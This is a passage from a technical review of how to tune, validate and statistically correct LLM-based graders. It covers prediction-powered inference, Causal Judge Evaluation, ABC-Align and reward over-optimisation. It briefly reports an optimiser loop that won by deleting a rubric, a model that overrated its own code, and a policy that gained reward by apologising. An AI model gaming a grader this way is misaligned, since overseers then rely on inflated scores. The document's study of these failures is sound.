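$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared shares of "pass" and "fail" when the verdicts and labels are pooled. Of the 85 changes in the main test set, 13 failed their tests, so a judge that passes everything agrees with 72 labels, or 85%. But "pass" then makes up 92% of the pooled verdicts and labels, so $P_e$ is 0.859 and $\pi$ is −0.08.

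The tests were the ground truth in this experiment. The judge had no access to them and instead compared each change with the one that engineers had made.

| Judge | Failures caught | Rejections that were correct | Good changes passed | $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50% | 42% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Original prompt, pass mark refitted on training data | 69% | 35% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Rewritten prompt | 64% | 68% | 95% | 0.60 |

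The original prompt reached a $\pi$ of only 0.42, even when Shahidi and colleagues chose its pass mark using the test labels. Applying an increasing map to the scores and then a pass mark gives the same verdicts as some pass mark on the original scores, so no such map could have matched the new prompt. The edits must have changed how the code changes ranked against each other, as the company needs to do with its notes. Compared with the original prompt at its original pass mark, the new prompt caught only about two more failures and rejected about four fewer good changes. Compared with the original prompt at the pass mark chosen using the test labels, the 95% interval for the gain in $\pi$ excluded zero in all three repetitions of the scoring, though the tuning was run only once.

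Shahidi and colleagues then retuned the prompt of a judge that assesses performance improvements proposed by an AI agent, using merged and abandoned changes as labels. On 17 new changes, $\pi$ rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but correct verdicts rose only from 10 to 13, and the 95% interval for the gain in $\pi$ runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The new prompt was fitted to a newer version of the agent's workflow. On 16 changes from the older versions, which the old prompt had been fitted to, correct verdicts fell from 12 to 8 and $\pi$ from 0.50 to −0.02.

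Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, saw the same specialisation when they repeatedly retuned a judge of customer-service chats against human scores. Just before they abruptly changed the mix of chats, one rubric-rewriting method had reduced the judge's error to 58% below that of the original prompt. Right after the change, the tuned rubric's error was 12% higher than the original's. After two more rounds of tuning, it was 25% lower.

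### Six rounds on a code-quality judge

Rewriting the rubric doesn't always help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automatic prompt tuning, describes a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of them. For the other 39, scores from a reference judge served as ground truth. That judge had been tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average.

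| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

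Four rounds of edits to the rubric did not improve the judge's agreement with the labels. The sixth version left the rubric's wording alone and only made the judge explain itself before giving a score. Wahi concludes that constraints on the form of the output work better than advice about what to value. The evidence for that is thin, because the sixth version matched the labels on only three more repositories than the first, and each figure comes from a single run. The plateau over the earlier edits is more convincing, although it may reflect those particular edits as much as rubric tuning in general.

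Wahi also reports that a prompt tuned on a subset of 15 repositories matched the human scores on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set. That implies 12 matches out of 15 on the tuned repositories and about 16 out of 39, or 41%, on the rest. Overfitting probably explains much of the gap. But if these were the 15 repositories that the engineers had scored, the labels for the rest came from the reference judge, and its errors could explain some of the gap.

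In an early version of the loop, the optimiser made a worse mistake by replacing the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge wrote prose but gave no scores, and the software that read its answers silently recorded each missing score as a 3. On a five-point scale, a constant 3 can never be more than two points off, while the original judge had given 4s and 5s to repositories that people had rated lower. The mean absolute error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the prompt without a rubric. A person noticed the problem later. Scott's $\pi$ would have revealed it immediately, because it can't exceed zero for a judge that always gives the same score.

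### Agreement on held-out labels

The clearest evidence of overfitting in a judge's prompt comes from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models describe data faithfully when it contradicts what they know. The researchers scored 540 generated texts by hand and used them to tune a judge's prompt over several rounds, always running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. After freezing the prompt, they scored another 108 texts and tried the prompt on five judges. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

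| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek was the only model used in the tuning and the only judge whose agreement fell sharply. The edits probably corrected how DeepSeek happened to interpret the 540 texts. If they had simply put the answers in the prompt, the other judges' agreement should have fallen sharply too, because they were given the same prompt. If this explanation is right, a prompt can be overfitted for one model and work well for another, and the company would have to repeat its held-out test whenever it changed the grader's model.

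Chance could explain part of the fall. The share of exact matches dropped from 54.8% to 48.1%, which is only 1.3 standard errors. Kappa dropped by 0.205, a little over two standard errors if one treats kappa roughly like a correlation. Rerunning the same prompt on the tuning texts moved DeepSeek's kappa by far less, 0.024.

The choice of judge also changed the study's main result. With DeepSeek as the judge, texts based on false data scored 0.177 points lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, than texts based on true data. With Kimi K3, the difference was 0.049. If Kochelka and colleagues had kept DeepSeek, the judge they tuned, they would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

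### What ten test items can show

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) used far fewer labels. Five experts scored an AI assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, such as completeness, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The researchers used 20 questions for tuning and 10 for testing. They added some of the labelled answers to the judge's prompt as examples instead of rewriting the instructions. The judge's average agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86, with half credit for a half-point difference.

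Ten questions with four scores each give 40 scores, so the judge's total credit rose from 32 to 34.5. That is a net gain of five half-point steps. The most favourable possibility is that five questions improved by one step each and none got worse. If the examples had no effect, each question that changed would be equally likely to improve or get worse, and all five would move in the same direction with probability

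$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

The result is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even on the most favourable reading. The evidence is weaker still if several of the steps came from the same question.

If a grader giving accept-or-reject verdicts agrees with physicians on 8 of 10 notes, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate runs from 44% to 97%. Even if it agrees on all 10, its true rate could be as low as 69%. A test this small can detect a prompt that no longer works at all, but it can't show that one working prompt is better than another.

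### Scoring answers to unseen questions

Testing a rubric on held-out answers to the same question covers only part of what a developer wants from it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, also tested on unseen questions. They used about 17,000 human-scored answers to ten short-answer questions from school tests. Their optimiser edited general advice on how to write a rubric, rather than a rubric itself, and the advice could not mention the content of any question. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the advice to write a rubric and then scored the answers with it.

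When they tuned and tested on different answers to the same question, the advice improved agreement in 27 of 30 cases. The resulting rubrics usually beat the ones experts wrote for human scorers. On four of the ten questions, the model's agreement was worse with the experts' rubrics than with no rubric.

Advice tuned on one question beat the untuned advice on another in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the starting advice. But it matched advice tuned on the new question in only 3% of cases when the optimiser had started from a single sentence, and in 27% when it had started from a detailed five-step procedure. Starting from the single sentence often led to the best results on the original question, but it left the optimiser more freedom to learn that question's peculiarities. Forbidding any mention of the content therefore didn't stop the advice from specialising.

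In one such failure, scorers had to judge how critical a stance the student had taken, which is a matter of degree. Under the starting advice, the model listed key elements and counted them, and the optimiser then made the definitions stricter. The number of answers that people had scored 0 and the model scored 1 fell from 51 to 9, but the opposite error rose from 11 to 82. A rule like AutoRefine's, which pairs each new reason to fail with a reason to pass, might have limited the damage.

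The company would face the same problem if it tuned its grader on notes from one clinic and then used it at another. To check for this, it would need to test the grader on notes from a clinic not used in the tuning. It would also have fewer labels than Wang and colleagues, who had more than a thousand scored answers for each question.

### Wrong labels and disagreement between experts

So far, the labels have counted as correct. Suppose instead that a physician's verdict is wrong on a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of notes. A grader that is truly right with probability $a$ then agrees with the physician at a rate of

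$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

If the physicians mislabel 10% of examples ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), a perfect grader agrees with 90% of the labels. A grader that is right 80% of the time agrees with 74%, and one that is right 85% of the time agrees with 78%, so a 5-point improvement in accuracy raises agreement by only 4 points. If the tuned grader agrees with 97 of the 100 calibration labels, it has probably learned some of the physicians' mistakes.

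The company can't observe $\varepsilon$, but it can estimate it from how often two physicians agree on the same notes. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which is 82% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In that case, the grader's best possible agreement with one physician is 90%, higher than the 82% agreement between physicians.

Real experts also often disagree because they read the criteria differently. Granqvist and colleagues' five experts agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete (chance-corrected agreement of 0.63), but much less on the other three qualities (0.12 to 0.27). One of these was whether the assistant had done as much as it should, and individual experts marked anywhere from 1 to 13 of the 30 answers as falling short. A grader tuned to the majority vote learns the more lenient reading. Collecting more labels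 won't resolve the disagreement, so the experts need to agree on the criteria before anyone tunes a grader to their scores.

Rewording a grader's instructions can't help it find errors that its inputs don't reveal. When Shahidi and colleagues removed the engineers' version of each code change from the inputs, tuning reached a $\pi$ of only 0.35 on the validation set. They then gave two teams of engineers 36 changes that had failed hidden tests. Without seeing the tests, one team missed 33 of the failures and the other missed 32.

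AutoRefine tries to remove such labels before tuning. A language model called the teacher reads each training change with its outcome and drops the label if nothing in the change explains it. To test this, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels on 185 changes. The teacher dropped 13 of the 24 good changes that they had relabelled as abandoned, but also 16 of the 73 that engineers really had abandoned. It kept 19 of the 22 bad changes relabelled as merged. The share of wrong labels fell only from 24.9% to 20.4%. AutoRefine rightly leaves the validation set unfiltered, because removing the labels that one language model can't explain would make another language model look more accurate than it is.

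The company could also reduce errors by having three physicians read each note and taking the majority verdict. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and independent mistakes, this cuts the share of wrong labels to 2.8%, but 200 readings then cover only 67 notes. When comparing two graders, the value of $n$ labels is proportional to $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, because wrong labels shrink the measured difference by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$. That gives 128 for reading 200 notes once and about 60 for reading 67 notes three times, so the company should have more notes read once each instead of fewer notes read three times.

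The optimiser may write a rule to explain a physician's slip in the labels it reads, so a second opinion is worth paying for when the grader and the physician disagree on one of those notes. The company shouldn't do the same with its held-out notes, because re-reading just the disagreements can raise the grader's measured agreement but never lower it.

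## Combining a few true labels with many proxy scores

Even a well-tuned grader will make some errors. If the company only wants to know what share of its notes physicians would accept, it doesn't need to correct individual scores. It can estimate the grader's average error from the labelled notes and subtract that from the average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalized this approach into a method that gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the proxy works.

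### Correcting the average

Suppose the grader's 10,000 scores average 0.80. Physicians read a random 200 of the notes and accept 70% of them, while the grader's scores for the same 200 average 0.81. The grader therefore overrates notes by about 0.11, and the estimated acceptance rate for all 10,000 is

$$0.80 + (0.70 - 0.81) = 0.69.$$

With $N$ scored notes and $n$ labelled ones, the general formula is

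$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - S_j).$$

Its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[S] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, so the grader's bias cancels, whatever its size or cause. This requires the labelled notes to come from the same distribution as the rest. If physicians had read only notes that looked suspicious, the 0.11 would describe the grader's error on only those notes.

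The plain average of the 200 labels, 0.70, is also unbiased, so the grader can improve only the estimate's precision. The labelled notes scored 0.01 above the overall average, which suggests that the physicians happened to get slightly better notes than usual. The formula lowers the estimate to compensate.

If the labelled and unlabelled notes are separate sets, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y - S)}{n}.$$

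In the example, the 200 labelled notes are among the 10,000, but so small an overlap barely changes the result. The first term is tiny because there are so many scores. The second replaces $\text{Var}(Y)/n$, the variance of the labels' average, so the grader helps only if its errors vary less than the labels do. Overrating every note by exactly 0.11 would not increase the second term, since a constant error has no variance.

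An erratic grader can make the estimate worse than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{S}_{\text{all}} - \bar{S}_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the grader. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ chosen without looking at the labels. The variance is smallest at

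$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, S)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(S)},$$

where it is about $(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)/n$ if $N$ is much larger than $n$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the verdicts.

Suppose the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 with the physicians' verdicts. The labels alone give a 95% margin of error of 6.4 percentage points. Using the scores with $\lambda = 1$ widens it to 6.5 points, while the best weight, $\lambda = 0.45$, narrows it to 6.1. With a correlation of 0.6, the best weight gives a margin of 5.1 points, and scoring a million more notes would narrow the margin by less than a tenth of a point.

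*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measures the benefit by the share of human labels that a metric saves at the same precision, which is about $\rho^2$. A grader with a correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the labels, so 128 labels with the grader give the same precision as 200 without it. A grader with a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. The paper compares machine translation systems, so its $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and human score differences when two systems translate the same text. A metric that is negatively correlated with human judgment can also save labels, because $\lambda$ is then negative.

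In practice the company has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same 200 labels. If the data are normally distributed, estimating it multiplies the variance by about $(n-2)/(n-3)$, which adds 0.5% with 200 labels and 14% with ten. *Regression for the Mean* warns that PPI++ can perform poorly when labels are scarce.

The method can also chain several graders. Suppose a small grader scores 100,000 notes, a frontier model also scores 2,000 of them, and physicians label 200 of those. The small grader averages 0.79 overall. On the 2,000 notes, it averages 0.80 and the frontier model 0.74. On the 200, the frontier model averages 0.76 and physicians accept 70%. The estimate is $0.79 + (0.74 - 0.80) + (0.70 - 0.76) = 0.67$. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats this chain as one of many possible designs and calculates how to divide a fixed budget among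 the graders. Its method relies mainly on cheap graders when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows.

Some measures combine several labels. For example, search engineers often measure the share of a query's top results that are relevant, but people label one document at a time. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the formula to measures calculated per query from labels on individual documents.

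### Correcting a judge's yes-or-no verdicts

When the judge only accepts or rejects, there is an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two error rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good notes that the judge accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad notes that it rejects. If the true acceptance rate is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share

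$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Such a judge would accept 60% of notes when physicians would accept 50%, and 84% when they would accept 90%. It therefore overrates weak policies and underrates strong ones, so a true improvement of 40 points looks like 24. To correct for this, the company estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from its labelled notes and inverts the formula.

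Dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ magnifies every sampling error. For this judge the factor is 1.7, and for one that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of note it is 5. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. With 200 labels, 10,000 judged notes and a true acceptance rate of 70%, their formulas give these 95% margins:

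| Method | Judge right on 60% of good and bad notes | Judge right on 90% of good and 70% of bad notes | Judge right on 95% of good and bad notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 8.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 34.3 | 8.3 | 3.5 |

Chen and colleagues prove that when samples are large and the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, no other standard estimator beats prediction-powered inference with the best $\lambda$. For ratings on a scale, fitting a curve that relates ratings to true labels can do better than using a single weight.

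They then tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, using 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best $\lambda$, 0.35 to 0.44 with $\lambda = 1$, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. But the usual formula, applied to the labels alone (41 to 49 per pair), gives narrower intervals, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The two AI judges were barely better than chance on some of these comparisons, so they apparently added nothing to the labels.

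Lee and colleagues calculate when the sensitivity and specificity correction beats using the labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, even at a 50% acceptance rate, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

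### When the share of good outputs changes

The older sensitivity and specificity correction is more reliable when a new policy produces a different share of good notes. Suppose the company labels notes from the old policy, and physicians accept 70% of them while the judge accepts 72%. The company then uses the judge on a new policy whose true acceptance rate is 50%, and the judge accepts 60% of the new notes. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old error of 2 points and gives 58%. The sensitivity and specificity correction gives $(0.60 + 0.70 - 1)/0.6 = 0.50$, which matches the true rate.

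The correction works here because the judge's accuracy on good notes and on bad notes hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption if the judge and its prompt stay the same. The assumption fails if the new policy makes a different kind of mistake. Suppose the new policy's bad notes contain so many invented vital signs that the judge now rejects only 30% of the bad notes. It would then accept 80% of all notes, and the correction would give an estimate of 83% good notes when the true share is still 50%. Prediction-powered inference would give 78%.

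### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, add recalibration to the prediction-powered formula. They fit a map $f$ from proxy score to true outcome, average the corrected scores, and then add the mean error that remains on the labelled outputs:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f^{(-j)}(S_j)\big).$$

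The map comes from isotonic regression, and $f^{(-j)}$ is the map fitted without the group of labels that contains output $j$. This cross-fitting is essential because isotonic regression always matches the average label in its own calibration set, so the errors from a single fit would sum to exactly zero and provide no correction. The preferred version of the map also uses each answer's length.

The test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, each answered by five policies. The starting policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and the others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap proxy, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the reference judge.

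A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Intervals based on the raw proxy scores never contained it in 50 repetitions. The company would have the same problem if it trusted its grader's average of 0.80. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 10,000 scores, the interval would run from 0.794 to 0.806, while the true rate is probably near 0.69.

| How the interval was calculated | Intervals containing the reference judge's value |
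|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0% |
| Recalibrated scores, treating the fitted map as exact | 15–52% |
| Adding an estimate of the map's own uncertainty | 70–89% |
| Adding the mean remaining error and refitting the map on 2,000 resampled datasets | 93–99% |

The ranges cover experiments with 250 to 2,500 prompts, of which 5% or 25% were labelled. They exclude the unhelpful policy, which Landesberg and Narayan included to make the method fail. The map's uncertainty matters so much because a few labels determine the map, and any error in it affects every corrected score.

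When the method used all the prompts and labels for 5% of them, it put 99% of policy pairs in the same order as GPT-5. Scoring everything this way cost about $4 instead of $55. Averaged over all sample sizes and shares of labels, the method ordered 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw scores. Recalibrating without answer length gave only 92%, so most of the improvement came from removing the proxy's length bias. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy, which was much worse than the others, so ordering those four correctly and guessing the rest would already give 70%.

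Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate each policy using only the starting policy's answers, giving more weight to answers that the policy being evaluated would be likely to write. This method ordered only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, because the starting policy rarely wrote answers typical of the others.

They compared their method with the older sensitivity and specificity correction on 9,999 Chatbot Arena preferences. When the calibration set resembled the test set, their method's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for the older correction. They then built calibration sets in which the first answer won 30% of comparisons instead of the natural 51%. Their method's estimate fell by 0.14, about two-thirds of that 21-point drop, while the older correction stayed within 0.007 of the truth. With a weak judge, a recalibrated estimate depends heavily on the success rate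 in the calibration set.

### Testing the correction on a new policy

A map fitted on one policy's outputs may be wrong for another's. To check this, Landesberg and Narayan collect true labels for some of the new policy's outputs and test whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[Y - f(S)\big] = 0,$$

where $\pi'$ is the new policy. The quantity in brackets is the residual, the error left after recalibration. Its average is exactly the difference between the policy's true value and the value estimated from its corrected scores.

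Suppose the corrected scores for a new policy's notes average 0.85. Physicians review a random sample of 100 of these notes, whose corrected scores also average 0.85, and accept 70. The mean residual is 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, so the mean is almost four standard errors below zero and the map fails the test. The company then has to refit the map with labels from the new policy or stop quoting an acceptance rate for it.

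In the Chatbot Arena experiment, three of the four new policies passed the test. The unhelpful one failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the corrected scores overrated it by an average of 31 points out of 100. It still ranked last because it was so much worse than the others. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions, and unit tests determined the true outcomes. The mean residual was −0.065, a statistically significant difference that suggests the model overrated its own work.

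Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With a standard deviation of 0.4, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point shift. 200 labels give the same chance of detecting an 8-point shift, so a policy with a 5-point shift would often pass.

The test checks only the average, so it also misses errors that cancel out. The earlier grader that underrated brief notes and overrated padded ones would pass if the two kinds were equally common. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual within each tenth of the scores, which would expose this grader. With 100 labels, though, each tenth would contain only ten. Rare outputs with inflated scores are even harder to find, because they barely move the average.

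### Training with corrected gradients

A model learns from gradients, which show how to change its weights to reduce its error on a batch of examples. A batch's gradient is an average over its examples, so the prediction-powered formula also applies to it:

$$g_\lambda = g_n + \lambda\,\big(g_N^f - g_n^f\big).$$

Here $g_n$ is the gradient from the $n$ labelled examples in the batch, $g_n^f$ is the gradient from the same examples with the proxy's labels, and $g_N^f$ is the gradient from $N$ other examples that have only proxy labels. The bracketed term again averages to zero, so the proxy's bias doesn't affect the expected gradient.

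The labelled examples still limit the precision. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the variance of $g_\lambda$ can never fall below $S/n$, where

$$S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

In this formula, $S$ is a variance instead of a score. The variance of a single example's gradient is $\sigma^2$ with its true label and $\sigma_f^2$ with its proxy label, and $C$ is the covariance between the two gradients. $S$ is therefore the variation in the true gradients that the proxy gradients can't predict, and adding proxy labels doesn't reduce it. It corresponds to $(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)$ for the average score.

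ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It uses the weighted average

$$\hat g = a\,g_\lambda + (1 - a)\,g_N^f,$$

so $a = 1$ gives the unbiased gradient and $a = 0$ trusts the proxy completely. Let $B$ be the size of the proxy's bias, the distance between the average proxy gradient and the average true one. With plenty of proxy labels and the best $\lambda$, the expected squared error is

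$$(1-a)^2 B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

For $B^2 = 0.04$ and $S = 1$, this gives:

| Labelled examples, $n$ | Weight $a^*$ | Squared error, unbiased gradient | Squared error, ABC-Align | Squared error, proxy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
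| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.0010 | 0.00098 | 0.040 |

With 25 labelled examples, the proxy's bias causes as much error as the noise in the labels, and averaging the two gradients halves the error compared with using either alone. With 1,000 examples, the reduction in noise from including the proxy no longer justifies the bias it adds.

Nobody knows $B$ in advance, so Frankel and colleagues estimate it during training. One version of their method splits the labelled batch in half and computes the difference between the proxy gradient and the true gradient in each half. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the dot product of the two differences equals $B^2$ on average. However, if none of the labelled notes contain invented vital signs, the estimate won't include the bias such notes cause.

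Minimising the error of each step also doesn't necessarily minimise the error of the whole run. Noise from fresh labels partly averages out over thousands of steps, while a bias pushes the model in the same direction each time. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee retains a term for this bias, and they describe a variant that gradually removes it. But a company with only 100 labels has to reuse them, and the noise from reused labels doesn't average out either.

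### How well ABC-Align worked

In most of their experiments, Frankel and colleagues made the proxy labels by flipping true labels at random. In one, they trained the final layer of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. With true labels for 1% of the training pairs, or about 780, and 20% of the proxy labels flipped, ABC-Align's reward model chose the better answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for the unbiased method and 64% for training on the true labels alone.

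Random flips are an easy kind of error, because they don't favour any type of answer. A second test used real reward models as proxies, with true labels for 5% of the pairs:

| Proxy | Agreement with true labels | True labels alone | All labels pooled | Unbiased gradient | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
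| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The last row is hard to explain. A proxy that agrees with the truth half the time contains no information about which answer is better, so ABC-Align should at best match the 66% from true labels alone. Instead, it gained 5 points. It also did better with the second proxy than with the more accurate first one. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than the proxy's information, such as a regularising effect or chance.

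Frankel and colleagues also trained a language model directly on preference pairs with DPO. With 5% of the pairs labelled and 10% of the proxy labels flipped, the model ranked the better answer higher in 72% of held-out pairs, compared with 69% for the unbiased method and 64% for true labels alone. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the test used a reference judge in place of ground truth. It measured how well the model ranked existing answers, not the quality of the answers it wrote.

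In the last experiment, the policy, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on its own outputs. It learned to solve school mathematics problems with GRPO, writing eight solutions per problem. A program checked the answers to some problems, which gave true outcomes, and a reward model scored the rest. The method computes GRPO's advantages separately for the two sources, then combines the gradients. Mixing the rewards first would change the result, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. The policy solved 72.1% of the test problems when 5% of the training problems were checked, and 75.2% when 30% were checked. The unbiased method scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

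The theory behind the GRPO version requires that the labelled and unlabelled problems come from the same distribution and that the current policy write all the solutions. An answer checker makes this easy because it can label new solutions at every step. The company's 200 physician labels are all for notes from the starting policy. To meet the same requirements, physicians would have to label new notes after every update, and the company trains on a grader because they can't.

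## How optimising a policy moves it away from the calibration data

Suppose the company's corrected grader passes its final test because its scores match the physicians' verdicts on the 50 held-out notes. Those notes came from the starting policy. Training favours notes that the grader scores highly, including ones it overrates, and the held-out set may contain hardly any overrated notes.

For a single prompt and the exact KL formula, the grader's average error on the new policy's notes is

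$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[S - Y] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(S - Y)\,e^{\beta S}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta S}]}.$$

The held-out test estimates the unweighted average of $S - Y$, but the new policy's quality depends on this weighted average. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by its prediction error.

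The company could apply the same weights to its held-out labels, but a few high-scoring notes would soon carry nearly all the weight. If the starting policy's scores are roughly normal, $n$ weighted labels are worth about $n e^{-2\,\text{KL}}$ unweighted ones. Fifty labels would be worth about seven at a KL divergence of 1 and less than one at 2. Some of the experiments below reach KL divergences above 200.

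### Policy shift, overfitting and new prompts

Overfitting, training and a change of users can all make a grader less accurate than its calibration set suggested. The company can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. Suppose physicians label enough notes of each kind to give these results:

| Notes | Grader's average error | Likely cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 0.00 | |
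| New notes from the starting policy | 0.02 | Overfitting |
| Notes from the trained policy, same clinic | 0.15 | Training |
| Notes from the trained policy, another clinic | 0.19 | New prompts |

A simpler correction or more labels from the starting policy would reduce the overfitting. Neither would reduce the increase from training by much, because the starting policy rarely writes the notes that cause it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this increase the reward-model generalisation gap, which it defines as the difference in prediction quality between the training data and the optimised policy's outputs.

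Unlike a change of clinic, training also pushes the error in one direction. The grader might overrate or underrate notes from a new clinic, but training favours whatever the grader overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so the policy could raise its score by apologising.

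### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised language models against each smaller reward model and tracked the reference judge's score.

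That score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the starting policy's score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

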